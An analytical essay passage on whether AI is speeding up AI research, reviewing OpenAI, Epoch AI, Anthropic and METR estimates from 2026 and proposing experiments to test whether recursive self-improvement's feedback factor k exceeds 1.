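OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI says that people are still central to the work.

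OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If a team with the agents and 60 percent of its staff would get as much done as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate rests on a hypothetical survey question, but it is much lower than fourfold. The researchers would also give up a smaller share of computing power than of staff, which is some evidence that computing power is the scarcer input.

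These figures don't measure how fast AI itself is improving. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate, with data to December 2025, was about 15 points a year. So the best publicly known models were improving quickly and steadily, with no sign of further acceleration.

Anthropic has committed itself to a definition of acceleration, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. By early November, it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

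The same week, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how METR reached it. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is a common name for AI improving AI.) METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It had test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three that were better than any the public had seen. From about October 2025, the scores rose roughly twice as fast as before. METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause. It thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the change but could not explain why it had lasted. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

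Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. This is quite possible, but METR says the true figure could be as low as 1.3. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure from the public version, so outsiders must trust METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed material on this point too.

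METR's estimate and Epoch AI's steady 14 points can both be correct. Epoch AI tracks the best public score by any company's model, while METR looked at a single company and included its unreleased models.

If METR is right, AI has sped up the research itself by much more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance does not directly increase (Linch, 2026, *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*). Suppose, using figures in Cunningham and colleagues, that computing for training grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Doubling the overall pace with the same growth in computing would require algorithmic efficiency to grow about 40-fold a year. That is more than three times the old rate, since three years at the old rate would give only a 27-fold gain. An effect that large should be visible in many places, so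 it is unfortunate that Anthropic removed so much of the evidence.

Even a real doubling would not show that k exceeds 1. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But Rodriguez describes the scores as following a line that became steeper around October 2025. A single large boost to research from AI, like Hanson's one-time jump, would produce this pattern if AI added little more afterwards. If k were above 1, the line should keep bending upwards. A year of scores from one company's models is too short a record to distinguish the two. Even if the line did keep bending, that would not show that k exceeds 1, because staff, computing and the use of AI were all growing during that year.

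### What would show that k exceeds 1

The growth equation describes what happens when outside help stays constant, so a convincing measurement would have to keep the number of people and the amount of computing fixed and change only the quality of the AI. A company could randomly assign research teams to an older or a newer model, give them the same computing budget, and after a few months compare how much more efficient each group had made the company's algorithms. Counting lines of code or asking people how productive they felt would not be enough.

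By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, k exceeds 1 if a model one index point better raises research output by more than 15 percent. An effect of that size would be hard to detect. If teams' results typically differ from the average by half, reliably finding a 15 percent difference takes roughly 200 teams using each model, more than most AI companies could spare. With models five points apart, the threshold becomes a doubling of output, and about ten teams using each model would be enough. That experiment would measure the average effect over the five points, so the effect of the newest point could be higher or lower.

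The company would also need a better figure for the returns to research, since the threshold varies between 7 and 18 percent depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress used. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI for research. As an easier alternative to an experiment on bottlenecks, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling only the researchers would add very little progress, computing is probably the limit.

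A chip shortage could provide a natural experiment. If a company's computing power and staff stayed level for a year while its algorithms improved faster every quarter, that would be strong evidence that k was above 1 during that year. The company would have to repeat the measurement with later models, because k can fall as the easy improvements run out.
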